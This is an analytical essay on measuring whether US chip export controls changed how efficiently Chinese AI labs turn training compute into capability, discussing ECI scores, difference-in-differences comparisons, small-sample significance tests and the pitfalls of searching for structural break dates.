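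The scores also change, because Epoch AI re-estimates them all together as new results come in. Qwen2.5-72B has 129.3 points in the table used here, but Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* page gives it 127. Re-estimation can move some scores more than others, which changes the slopes. On the Rosetta paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. Converted to ECI points, the paper's slopes for LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 are about 10, 11 and 7 points per tenfold increase in training compute, compared with 15, 19 and 8 in the table. The two scales agree well for models around GPT-4's level, so the later scale, used in the table, probably spreads weak models further apart. That would make slopes look steeper for early families than for later ones, regardless of their developers' access to chips.

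### How large a slope shift would have to be

The average slope is about 25 points for the four Chinese families released in 2023 and 15 for Qwen2.5-Coder, the only later Chinese family in the table. Two of the four, Yi and DeepSeek Coder, came out just after the October 2023 rule, too soon for it to have affected them. Someone looking only at the Chinese families could conclude that the rule cut the gain from extra compute by more than a third.

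Meta's slope fell by 11 points between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, even though the controls didn't restrict Meta's chips. Across the nine American families, slopes range from 3 to 25 points, with a standard deviation of 8. If Chinese slopes vary as much for reasons unrelated to the controls, the difference between the average slope of the four early families and the slope of the one later family would have to be about 21 points to be significant at the 5% level, so Qwen2.5-Coder's slope would have had to be below 4 points to show a significant fall.

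More families would help, but a study would need many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a fifth in the slope, from 15 points to 12, it would need about 115 Chinese families before the rule and as many after it. For a fall of half, from 15 points to 7.5, it would need about 19 in each period. Both estimates assume that slopes vary as much among Chinese families as among American ones. Some of the American spread comes from two-model families and distilled models, so a careful study could reduce it. But even if slopes varied only as much as those of the three Llama generations in the Rosetta paper, the study would still need about 25 families in each period to detect a fall of a fifth.

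Ordinary causes could also explain a change as large as Meta's. The smallest Llama 3.1 model used more compute than the largest Llama 2 model, and the slope may flatten as compute rises. Within Llama 3.1, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is 12 points between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only 4 between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models. How a lab divides extra compute between model size and training data may matter too. Maia Polo and colleagues allow the number of parameters and the amount of training data to affect skills separately, and report some evidence that the effect of one depends on the other. A lab that used its extra compute for larger models in one generation and for more data in the next could then have different slopes even if it used its chips equally efficiently in both.

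### What Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 could add

The best Chinese candidates for a longer comparison are Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which come in many sizes. Epoch's table has compute estimates for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, but an ECI score only for the largest. It also has compute estimates but no scores for Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch prioritizes testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is less complete.

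Qwen2.5-Coder is an imperfect substitute. Alibaba made it by training ordinary Qwen2.5 models further on code, and Epoch's figures appear to count only that extra training. Including the original training would multiply compute by about four at every model size. The slope would stay at about 15, but the line would be nine or ten points lower at any given compute. Within-family slopes are useful partly because errors of this kind don't affect them. Specialised models can also get low ECI scores even if they are very capable at their specialism.

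Scores on a single benchmark can fill part of the gap. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test that Mertens and colleagues used, for base models from both generations:

| Base model | Approximate compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro score | Log-odds after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3 × 10²³ | 34.6% | −0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 × 10²³ | 45.0% | −0.45 |
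| Qwen3-4B | 9 × 10²³ | 50.6% | −0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 65.5% | 0.48 |

The compute figures for the 3B and 4B models are scaled down by parameter count from Epoch's estimates for larger models in the same generation, which assumes that every size in a generation trained on the same amount of data. With these figures, the slope is about 1.3 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute for Qwen2.5 and 0.75 for Qwen3. This large fall may reflect the higher compute range of the Qwen3 models, which starts roughly where the range of the Qwen2.5 pair ends. Mertens and colleagues also found a much lower slope in the upper half of the compute range.

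The middle two rows allow a more direct comparison of efficiency. Qwen3-4B used about the same compute as Qwen2.5-7B and scored 5.6 percentage points higher, a gain equivalent to using roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, depending on the slope used to convert it. Alibaba released the two generations seven months apart. According to the report, several Qwen3 models also beat Qwen2.5 models of about twice their size on more than half of the benchmarks. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more data, however, so the smaller models did not use half the compute. By Epoch's estimates, Qwen3-8B used slightly more compute than Qwen2.5-14B.

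Anyone can download these models, so researchers could run the missing benchmarks and estimate both slopes properly. But both generations came out after October 2023. Alibaba's only models from before the rule with both a compute estimate and a score in Epoch's table are Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B.

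## Comparing Chinese labs with labs outside the controls

A comparison between countries might detect an intercept shift, which comparisons within model families can't do. It can also remove the effect of algorithmic progress that all labs share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average Chinese model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scored 115 in the year before a rule and 127 in the year after it. With enough models, a Chow test would find this 12-point break highly significant. But if models from labs elsewhere also gained 12 points with the same compute, going from 118 to 130, the rule probably didn't cause the Chinese gain. If they went from 118 to 133 instead, Chinese models fell three points further behind despite their own gain.

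Adding a time trend to a regression on Chinese models would account for steady progress, but not a sudden improvement. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, 11 months after the October 2023 rule and about when the rule's effects might have started to appear in released models. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In a test using only Chinese models, a gain that came from reasoning could easily be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

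### The estimate and its assumptions

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group:

shift = (China after − China before) − (others after − others before)

Within each period, the two groups' scores must be compared at the same amount of compute. Subtracting the other labs' change in score from the Chinese labs' change removes any lasting difference between the groups and any progress they share. In a regression with developer and period effects, the result of this subtraction is the coefficient on *China* × *After*.

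Alibaba and Meta are a small real example. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and each time Alibaba released a new generation of Qwen about two months later. The scores below come from Epoch's table. No Llama 2 model used exactly as much compute as Qwen-14B, so Meta's first score is estimated from a straight line between the scores of the smallest and largest Llama 2 models.

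| | Before the October 2023 rule | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10²³ | About 7.8 × 10²⁴ | |
| Alibaba's ECI | 111.8 (Qwen-14B) | 129.3 (Qwen2.5-72B) | +17.5 |
| Meta's ECI | 103.7 (Llama 2) | About 125 (Llama 3.1-70B) | +21 |
| Alibaba's lead | 8 | 4 | −4 |

At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a four-point fall is equivalent to losing nearly half the compute. But Epoch's interval for Qwen-14B's score is 18 points wide, and the index may exaggerate differences between weak models, which would inflate Alibaba's earlier lead.

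The estimate measures the effect of the controls only if the two groups would otherwise have made equal progress. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It fails if Chinese labs were already catching up, or if something else changed for them alone, such as Beijing's limits on chip imports.

Whether trends are parallel can depend on the scale. If one group's benchmark score rises from 10% to 23% and another's from 50% to 73%, both gain about 1 in log-odds, but the second gains 10 more percentage points. An analyst should choose the scale before looking at the result.

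The comparison also assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison group, and that Chinese labs did not change their behaviour before the "after" period because they expected the rule. If the groups use different amounts of compute, the regression also needs the correct slope between compute and capability to make them comparable.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best-known comparison of American and Chinese models doesn't hold compute fixed. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

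The blogger scaling01 (2026) gives a more recent estimate in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which examines Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese lab Moonshot announced in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. In both comparisons, the leading open-weight models came from the Chinese lab Z.ai.

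| Source | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average |
| scaling01, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3, or 6.1 from trend lines |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6, or 2.9 from trend lines |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity version of ECI | 6–7 |

These lags are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the American frontier reached the score that Chinese models have now. The forward-looking lag is how long Chinese models will take to reach today's American frontier. If scaling01's trend lines hold, Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Either lag can understate the gap if American labs keep their best models unreleased.

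The choice of benchmarks can change the direction of the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights coding and agent tasks. On that index, the lag of open models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, a month after that peak. It also puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to public tests. If Chinese labs did more of this tuning after an export rule, the change would appear in a regression as greater efficiency.

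Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. On the ECI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro in spring 2026, but the ECI's zero point is arbitrary, and subtracting 100 from every score would make the same gap 13%.

### What a steady lag can hide

A constant lag doesn't show that the relationship between compute and capability stayed the same. At 14 ECI points a year, seven months is worth about 8 points. If *R* is the American advantage in compute and *M* is how efficiently Chinese labs use compute relative to American ones, then

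8.2 = 15 × log₁₀(*R*/*M*)

which makes *R*/*M* about 3.5. Chinese labs could have 3.5 times less compute and equal efficiency, or ten times less compute and 2.9 times the efficiency. They could even have equal compute and be 3.5 times less efficient. All three give the same lag.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If the compute gap doubled while the lag stayed at 8 points, the relative efficiency of Chinese labs must also have doubled, which would be an upward intercept shift of 4.5 points. If the compute gap stayed the same, there was no shift. Epoch AI attributes the steady lag in capability to a roughly constant gap in total compute. That may be right, but it assumes that relative efficiency was also steady, which is what a break test is meant to check.

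The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A seven-month lag is worth 3.5 points when the frontier rises by 6 points a year, and more than twice that at the faster rate.

The ECI starts in January 2023, so it can't show whether the lag was longer or shorter before the first rule. It covers nine months before the October 2023 rule, but the four "before" models in the nine-model example all came out in September 2023, so they can't show whether Chinese and American labs were on parallel trends.

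### Which labs to compare with

Closed American labs seem the natural comparison because they lead the field, but they rarely disclose their compute. American open-weight models have better compute figures, though there are fewer of them and they aren't always their developers' best work. The choice matters a great deal, as these models from Epoch AI's table illustrate:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
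|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking (open) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Mistral's Mistral Medium 3 (closed, French) | May 2025 | Unknown | 134.9 |

Alibaba's model scores nearly 6 points higher than gpt-oss-120b with the same compute, which is equivalent to being about 2.4 times as efficient. But OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss-120b, and it scores 10 points higher than the open model, so the open model's score is probably a poor measure of how well OpenAI can use its chips.

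The comparison between Alibaba's model and GPT-5 depends almost entirely on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is assumed to add. GPT-5 used about 14 times as much compute and scores 4.7 points higher. At 15 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute should have added 17 points, so Alibaba looks nearly seven times as efficient as OpenAI. But the two largest Llama 3.1 models differ by only 4 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the extra compute should have added 4.6 points, and the two labs look equally efficient.

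The gap between China and the United States is also hard to separate from the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed closed ones by four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026, and the leading open models in its table are Chinese. Closed Chinese models offer one way to separate the two gaps. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through Alibaba's servers, scores 149.1, slightly less than the open Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Kimi K2.6, scores 158.2. This suggests that openness isn't the main cause of the Chinese lag, although a few models from different labs are weak evidence.

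That table has no scores for American open models newer than gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. Meta used to be the leading American open-weight developer, but its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, is closed. If Meta had switched near the date of an export-control rule, a regression using only open models could have shown a break simply because Meta had left the comparison group.

European labs avoid some of these problems, since they could buy Nvidia's best chips and, like Chinese labs, were behind the frontier. Mistral Medium 3 scored about 7 points lower than the updated DeepSeek-R1 released the same month, so a lab can fall well behind without chip controls. But Europe has few labs near the frontier, and Epoch has no compute estimate for Mistral Medium 3. Gulf labs, such as the developer of the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models, are a poor comparison because the October 2023 rule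 also required licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf.

### When labs learn from each other

Labs in the comparison group also learn from Chinese labs. If chip scarcity leads Chinese labs to methods worth 3 points, and American labs gain 2 points by reading the papers, the estimated shift is only 1 point, even though the controls caused a gain of 3. Chinese labs learn from American research too. Epoch AI notes that several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute. Researchers also move between labs in both directions. Epoch doubts that these exchanges help labs with little compute much more than they help the leaders.

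Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a bigger problem because it mostly benefits the lab that is behind. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though not tenfold. It doesn't take much data, as about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese lab MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The savings vary a lot between benchmarks. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on a set of hard science questions and by orders of magnitude on a mathematics test.

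If distillation tripled the efficiency of Chinese labs but did nothing for American ones, the Chinese intercept would rise by about 7 ECI points. An analyst could mistake this for better engineering under scarcity.

Distillation appears to be widespread. In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

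If Chinese labs distil because they are short of compute, the capability they gain is part of their response to the controls and belongs in the estimated effect, but it doesn't if they would have distilled even with more chips. Labs with plenty of chips also distil, usually from their own larger models.

Distillation can also make the parallel-trends assumption look more plausible than it is. A lab that trains on American models' outputs will tend to trail American labs by a steady margin, even if its own research has stalled. Parallel trends may therefore reflect copying rather than what would have happened without the controls.

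This problem is especially awkward for the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month, but American labs' safeguards against distillation had helped delay it, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source added that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, a comparison with American labs won't separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the safeguards.

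### Testing with a handful of labs

Even a sample of thousands of models would contain only a few affected labs, and models from the same lab aren't independent evidence. The usual remedy is to cluster standard errors by lab, but this needs many labs in both groups. With one lab in each group, as in the Alibaba and Meta example, a researcher can't tell whether a four-point change is unusual.

The economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed using the unaffected groups to estimate how much a group changes by chance. Suppose the changes at 20 labs outside the controls over the same period had a standard deviation of 6 points. The average change at three Chinese labs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points by chance. A shift would need to be about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level, or about 12 points with only one Chinese lab. The method assumes that chance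 affects Chinese labs as much as the others, which is doubtful if they are smaller or newer.

Another common method, the wild cluster bootstrap, creates artificial data in which the controls have no effect. It fits the regression with the effect set to zero, randomly flips or keeps the signs of all of each lab's residuals, and estimates the effect again. After many repetitions, the analyst checks whether the real estimate is unusually large compared with the artificial ones. James MacKinnon and Matthew Webb showed that this works badly when a policy affects very few groups. If there is only one Chinese lab, any real effect ends up in that lab's residuals, so the artificial data contain effects as large as the real one and the test almost never detects an effect. Estimating the effect before calculating the residuals causes the opposite error. That lab's residuals then largely cancel out,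 and the test detects effects far too often.

A permutation test is simpler. It measures how often a randomly chosen group of labs would differ from the rest by at least as much as the Chinese labs do. With one Chinese lab among ten, the lowest possible p-value is 10%, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. With three among ten, there are 120 possible groups, so the lowest possible p-value is below 1%.

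The ten developer effects from Mertens and colleagues' regression can illustrate this, though they measure lasting differences between labs, not changes after a rule. The three Chinese developers averaged 0.25 log-odds below the seven American ones. Of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten developers, 43 give a gap at least that large in either direction, so the p-value is 36% and the gap could easily be due to chance. A test for a break would apply the same procedure to each lab's change in efficiency.

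None of these methods solves the problem that the controls affected one country. If the Chinese government had increased research funding in the same month as an export rule, every Chinese lab would have benefited. A permutation test could then show a highly significant shift even if the rule had no effect, because the p-value only measures how unusual the change in Chinese labs was.

### Two studies with better control groups

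Studies of other export controls have found better comparisons within China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 US rule on products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 after public comments. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with Chinese firms that had imported only products in the dropped ones.

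Their regression gives each firm its own intercept and each county its own effect in each year, and lets firms with different earlier growth and innovation follow different paths. The data start years before the rule, so Liu and colleagues could check for parallel trends, and they saw no earlier divergence in R&D or patenting. After the rule, the value of controlled products that affected firms imported from the US fell by 89.5%. These firms' R&D spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison firms.

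The results are less certain than these figures suggest. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in R&D spending did not. When they instead reweighted the comparison firms to match earlier trends, the effects were similar in size but several were not significant, probably because the sample was much smaller. BIS also chose the 18 products partly by whether China could buy them elsewhere, so the selection wasn't random.

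*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studies the Entity List, which names firms that need a licence to receive American technology. BIS added firms in different years, so the study compares each year's newly listed firms with similar firms not yet listed or never listed. In its main estimates, which use 149 listed firms, listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on solvency. However, the sample includes only firms with at least three years of data after listing, so it leaves out many that might have failed.

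Albertson and colleagues also repeatedly matched each listed firm with a similar unlisted firm drawn at random, which let them study small groups, such as the firms in one industry. The bands of estimates from these draws show how much the result depends on the choice of comparison firms. They are not confidence intervals, so they don't replace the tests for a few affected labs.

Together, the two studies suggest that controls can make firms innovate more while making them smaller. Neither measures how much capability a lab gets from its compute, so a rise in patents or a fall in revenue doesn't necessarily mean that the intercept shifted up or down.

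The chip rules cover the whole country, so there is no group of uncontrolled Chinese labs like the importers of the 18 dropped products. But a rule affects some labs more than others. For the November 2026 rule, an analyst could compare Chinese labs that had relied heavily on chips rented abroad with those that mostly used chips in China. Both groups would face the same safeguards against distillation and the same policies from Beijing, although some labs may depend on distillation more than others. The analyst would need to know how much each lab relied on rented chips before the rule, which few labs disclose.

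## Searches for an unknown break date and how often they mislead

A comparison between labs, like a Chow test, needs a start date for the "after" period. Nobody knows how long a chip rule takes to affect released models, so an analyst might prefer to search for the date. Researchers who searched for breaks in AI capability found them in April 2024 and December 2025. The first date is six months after the October 2023 rule, and the second is the month President Trump announced H200 sales to China. But the models behind both breaks came from labs the controls did not restrict, so the rules are unlikely to be the cause.

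### The Rosetta Stone detector

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a detector for sudden accelerations in AI progress. It first estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, using the method behind the ECI. It then fits two straight segments to the capability over time of frontier models, those that set a record when they came out, and chooses the break date that fits best. It flags an acceleration if the later slope is more than twice the earlier one.

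On real data from 2023 onwards, the best break date was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, where one unit is about 24 ECI points. The ratio of 1.95 was just too low for the detector to flag an acceleration. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7 and moves the break to mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which uses ECI scores going back to December 2021, also puts the break in April 2024, with growth rising from about 8 points a year to about 15.

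The researchers also tried the detector on simulated data, where they knew whether there was a break. One typical setting has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of them. Capability rises in a straight line until 2027 and then speeds up. With moderate noise, the detector flagged a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times its baseline level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

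The detector also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data. One likely reason is that the rule uses only the ratio of the slopes, not how precisely the data determine each one. Few models set records, so the later segment can contain only a handful of points, and noise alone can double its slope. The paper calls the method "ad hoc" and recommends using it only to flag changes for further investigation.

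Because false alarms are so common, an alarm is weak evidence of a real acceleration. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had happened by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The April 2024 result did not trigger an alarm. In the average simulation without a break, chance would produce a ratio that high at least 38% of the time.

The case for a change in 2024 is stronger than this because other measures also show one. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Time horizons also started growing faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures, including the ECI and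 METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 onwards. These measures cover many of the same models, though, so their results are not independent.

### A scan with 17 models

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. Their main score is the computing time a human expert needs to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the AI model needs. A model that scores 2 needs half as much computing time as the expert. This compute multiplier applies to running experiments, not to training the model itself.

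One analysis ran a Chow test at every release date that left at least three models on each side, fitting straight lines to the logarithm of the score. The largest F-statistic was 26.5, on December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The score had doubled every 14 months before that date and has doubled every 3 months since.

The scan covers only 17 models, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and only six came out before GPT-5.2. It leaves out three models at each end, which is close to the usual 15% of the sample, but the large-sample thresholds for a search are unreliable with so little data. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore computed their own from 3,000 simulated series with no break, each made by adding randomly drawn residuals from the real data to the single line. They ran the whole scan on every series, and fewer than one in a thousand gave an F as large as 26.5.

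Their second measure is an example of why this was necessary. It scores the quality of a model's final result, regardless of the computing time it took. The same scan peaks on the same date, with an F of 7.2. This exceeds the large-sample threshold of about 5.9, but 12% of the artificial series produced an F at least as large, so the researchers kept a single trend for this measure.

To allow for uncertainty about the break date, they also resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and chose the date again each time. December 11 was chosen in 48% of these draws and the release date of GPT-5.4 in 20%, and most of the other draws chose the dates of nearby releases. The resulting 95% interval for the doubling time since the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months, compared with 2.3 to 4.8 months if the date is held fixed. But every draw uses the same 17 models, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from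 which models the labs happened to release.

That can matter a lot near the end of the data, where a break may depend on one or two models. The TasteVal break is fairly robust to removing the two newest models, as 82% of draws still showed a break without them. Anthropic's results for its Mythos Preview model are more fragile. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is at the release of Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend. But the later Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the normal range, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the discussion of that paper. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so a search that keeps only record-setting models would leave it out and still show the acceleration. Anyone who judges the November 2026 rule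 by the first one or two Chinese models released after it will have a similar problem.

### When a smooth curve looks like a break

A break search compares one straight line with two. If the true path is a smooth upward curve, two lines fit better than one even though nothing happened at the date between them. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proved that, with enough data, a break test will almost certainly report a break in such a series. The proof uses the share of the RSS that splitting the data removes:

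ρ = (RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / RSS of one line

With *T* observations, Chow's statistic is then

F = [(*T* − 4)/2] × ρ/(1 − ρ)

If the true trend is straight, ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, which cancels the growth of the first factor, so F stays bounded as the series gets longer. If the trend curves upward, the later line is steeper than the earlier one, and ρ stays above some positive constant at every candidate date. F then grows with the length of the series and eventually passes any threshold.

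A short invented series shows the problem. Suppose the best score on an ECI-like scale rises by one point in the first half-year, two in the second, three in the third, and so on:

| Jan 2022 | Jul 2022 | Jan 2023 | Jul 2023 | Jan 2024 | Jul 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 103 | 106 | 110 | 115 | 121 | 128 |

The series of eight scores has no break, but a search finds an apparent one. One line through all eight scores has a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 42. Splitting them after the fourth score cuts the RSS to 2, which gives an F of 40, and the slope appears to triple, from 4 points a year to 12. In a series with no break, an F this large would come up by chance less than 1% of the time, even allowing for the three possible dates with at least three scores on each side. The split falls between July 2023 and January 2024, and the midpoint is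 October 2023, the month of the second chip rule.

The false break moves when more data are added. If the series continues with 136 and 145 in 2026, F rises to 54 and the estimated break date shifts to between January and July 2024. The estimated date of a real break should stay roughly the same, so it is worth repeating any break search with different start and end dates.

The 2024 break passes this check, though not decisively. The main data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* run from the start of 2023 to late 2025, and April 2024 is suspiciously close to the middle. When Epoch AI started the data in December 2021 instead, the middle moved to around the end of 2023 but the break stayed in April 2024. This is mild evidence of a real change in 2024, and it would be stronger if more models from before 2023 had reliable scores.

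Vera-Valdés recommends testing for curvature by adding a curved term such as *t*² or *t* log *t* to the straight line and checking whether its coefficient is zero. A significant coefficient means that the pace has changed, but not necessarily on a particular date. This test also gives too many false alarms if analysts repeat it whenever new data arrive. In three of the five temperature records that Vera-Valdés studied, ordinary tests repeated every month would have indicated an acceleration six to seven and a half years earlier than tests that allowed for the repetition.

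A smooth acceleration can also escape detection. AI companies' safety policies include thresholds for when AI progress speeds up relative to its trend, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that the trend must be measured over a fixed period. If that period keeps moving forward, a steady acceleration may never count as a break. In the invented series, the latest half-year gain of 7 points is 4.7 times the average of the first two gains, but only 1.3 times the average of the two gains just before it.

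More complicated curves can fit real data too. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a single S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because they chose its parameters to minimise this error, which depends mostly on the few models with the longest time horizons. The curve also implies that growth began to slow in June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the results for Mythos Preview. Still, it shows that a good fit for two straight lines does not rule out a smooth curve.

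### What changed in 2024

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, are the leading explanation for the faster progress. In the Rosetta Stone data, every model that set a record after October 2024 is a reasoning model. Non-reasoning models seem to have improved at close to the old pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 units in June 2024 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 in February 2025. That is a rise of about 0.4 units a year, compared with 0.35 before the break. This comparison uses only two models, and labs may have been putting their best work into reasoning models by then.

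The main objection is that April 2024 is five months too early. The blog post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth in METR's time horizons to February or March 2024, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in METR's measure in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models. These two searches on the same measure differ by seven or eight months, so the estimated date can't settle the question.

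A sudden jump in capability can also make the estimated break date too early. Suppose the best ECI score grew by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points when reasoning models arrived, and then grew by 15 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one 3/(15 − 8) of a year, or about five months, before the jump. A search that requires the two segments to meet would therefore put the break around April 2024.

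The real jump seems to have been at least this large. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 2.16 on the Rosetta scale in September 2024. That was 0.35 units, or about 8 ECI points, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored three months earlier. The old pace would have added only about 2 points in that time. This may also explain why some earlier models appear to be on the faster trend. The two lines are less than 2 points apart for the first three months after they cross.

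Other explanations look weaker. OpenAI released its first model trained on human feedback in 2022, which is too early. Faster growth in training compute is unlikely because Epoch found no break in compute outside China. The October 2023 rule might have helped American labs by leaving them more chips to buy, but that should also have shown up in their compute. A change in how the benchmarks measure progress is harder to rule out. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch moved the ECI to a new statistical model in November 2026, so the searches are worth repeating on the new scores.

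Chinese labs soon built reasoning models too, so a researcher who searches for a break using only Chinese models could mistake the arrival of reasoning models for an effect of the October 2023 rule.

### Placebo dates and unaffected labs

One safeguard is to run the same test on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If the breaks at those dates are as large as the one at the real date, the break at the real date is not unusual.

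*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used this method to study the relationship between AI patents and Google searches about AI. For each month of 2022, it compared a single model of the surrounding two years with separate models of the year before and the year after. Four of the months had AI milestones, such as the launch of ChatGPT, and the other eight were placebos. Splitting the data helped most in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th out of 12. But when the months were ranked by how much the relationship shifted, ChatGPT's launch came first. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could have argued either that the launch changed the relationship or that it did not.

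The chip rules changed so often that few dates can serve as placebos. Suppose each change could affect released models 6 to 12 months later. If the data cover 2023 to 2026 and the search leaves out 15% at each end, only 12 months fall outside the effect windows of all changes made through the end of 2025 (November 2023 to March 2024 and November 2024 to May 2025). Even if the break at the real date were larger than at all 12 placebo dates, the p-value would be 1 in 13, or 7.7%. Neighbouring months also share most of their data, so the 12 placebos provide less information than 12 independent ones would.

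Comparison with labs outside the controls provides a better check. Suppose the scores in the invented series belong to American labs, and Chinese labs always score 8 points lower. A search on the Chinese scores finds the same false break, with the same F of 40, but a search on the gap between the two groups finds no break because the gap is constant. If a rule had held the Chinese labs back from January 2024, the gap might have been 8, 8, 8, 8, 10, 11, 12 and 13 points, and the search would correctly put the break after the fourth value. In real data the gap contains the noise of both groups, so a search on the gap needs more models to detect a change of a given size. The search should also compare scores at the same compute.

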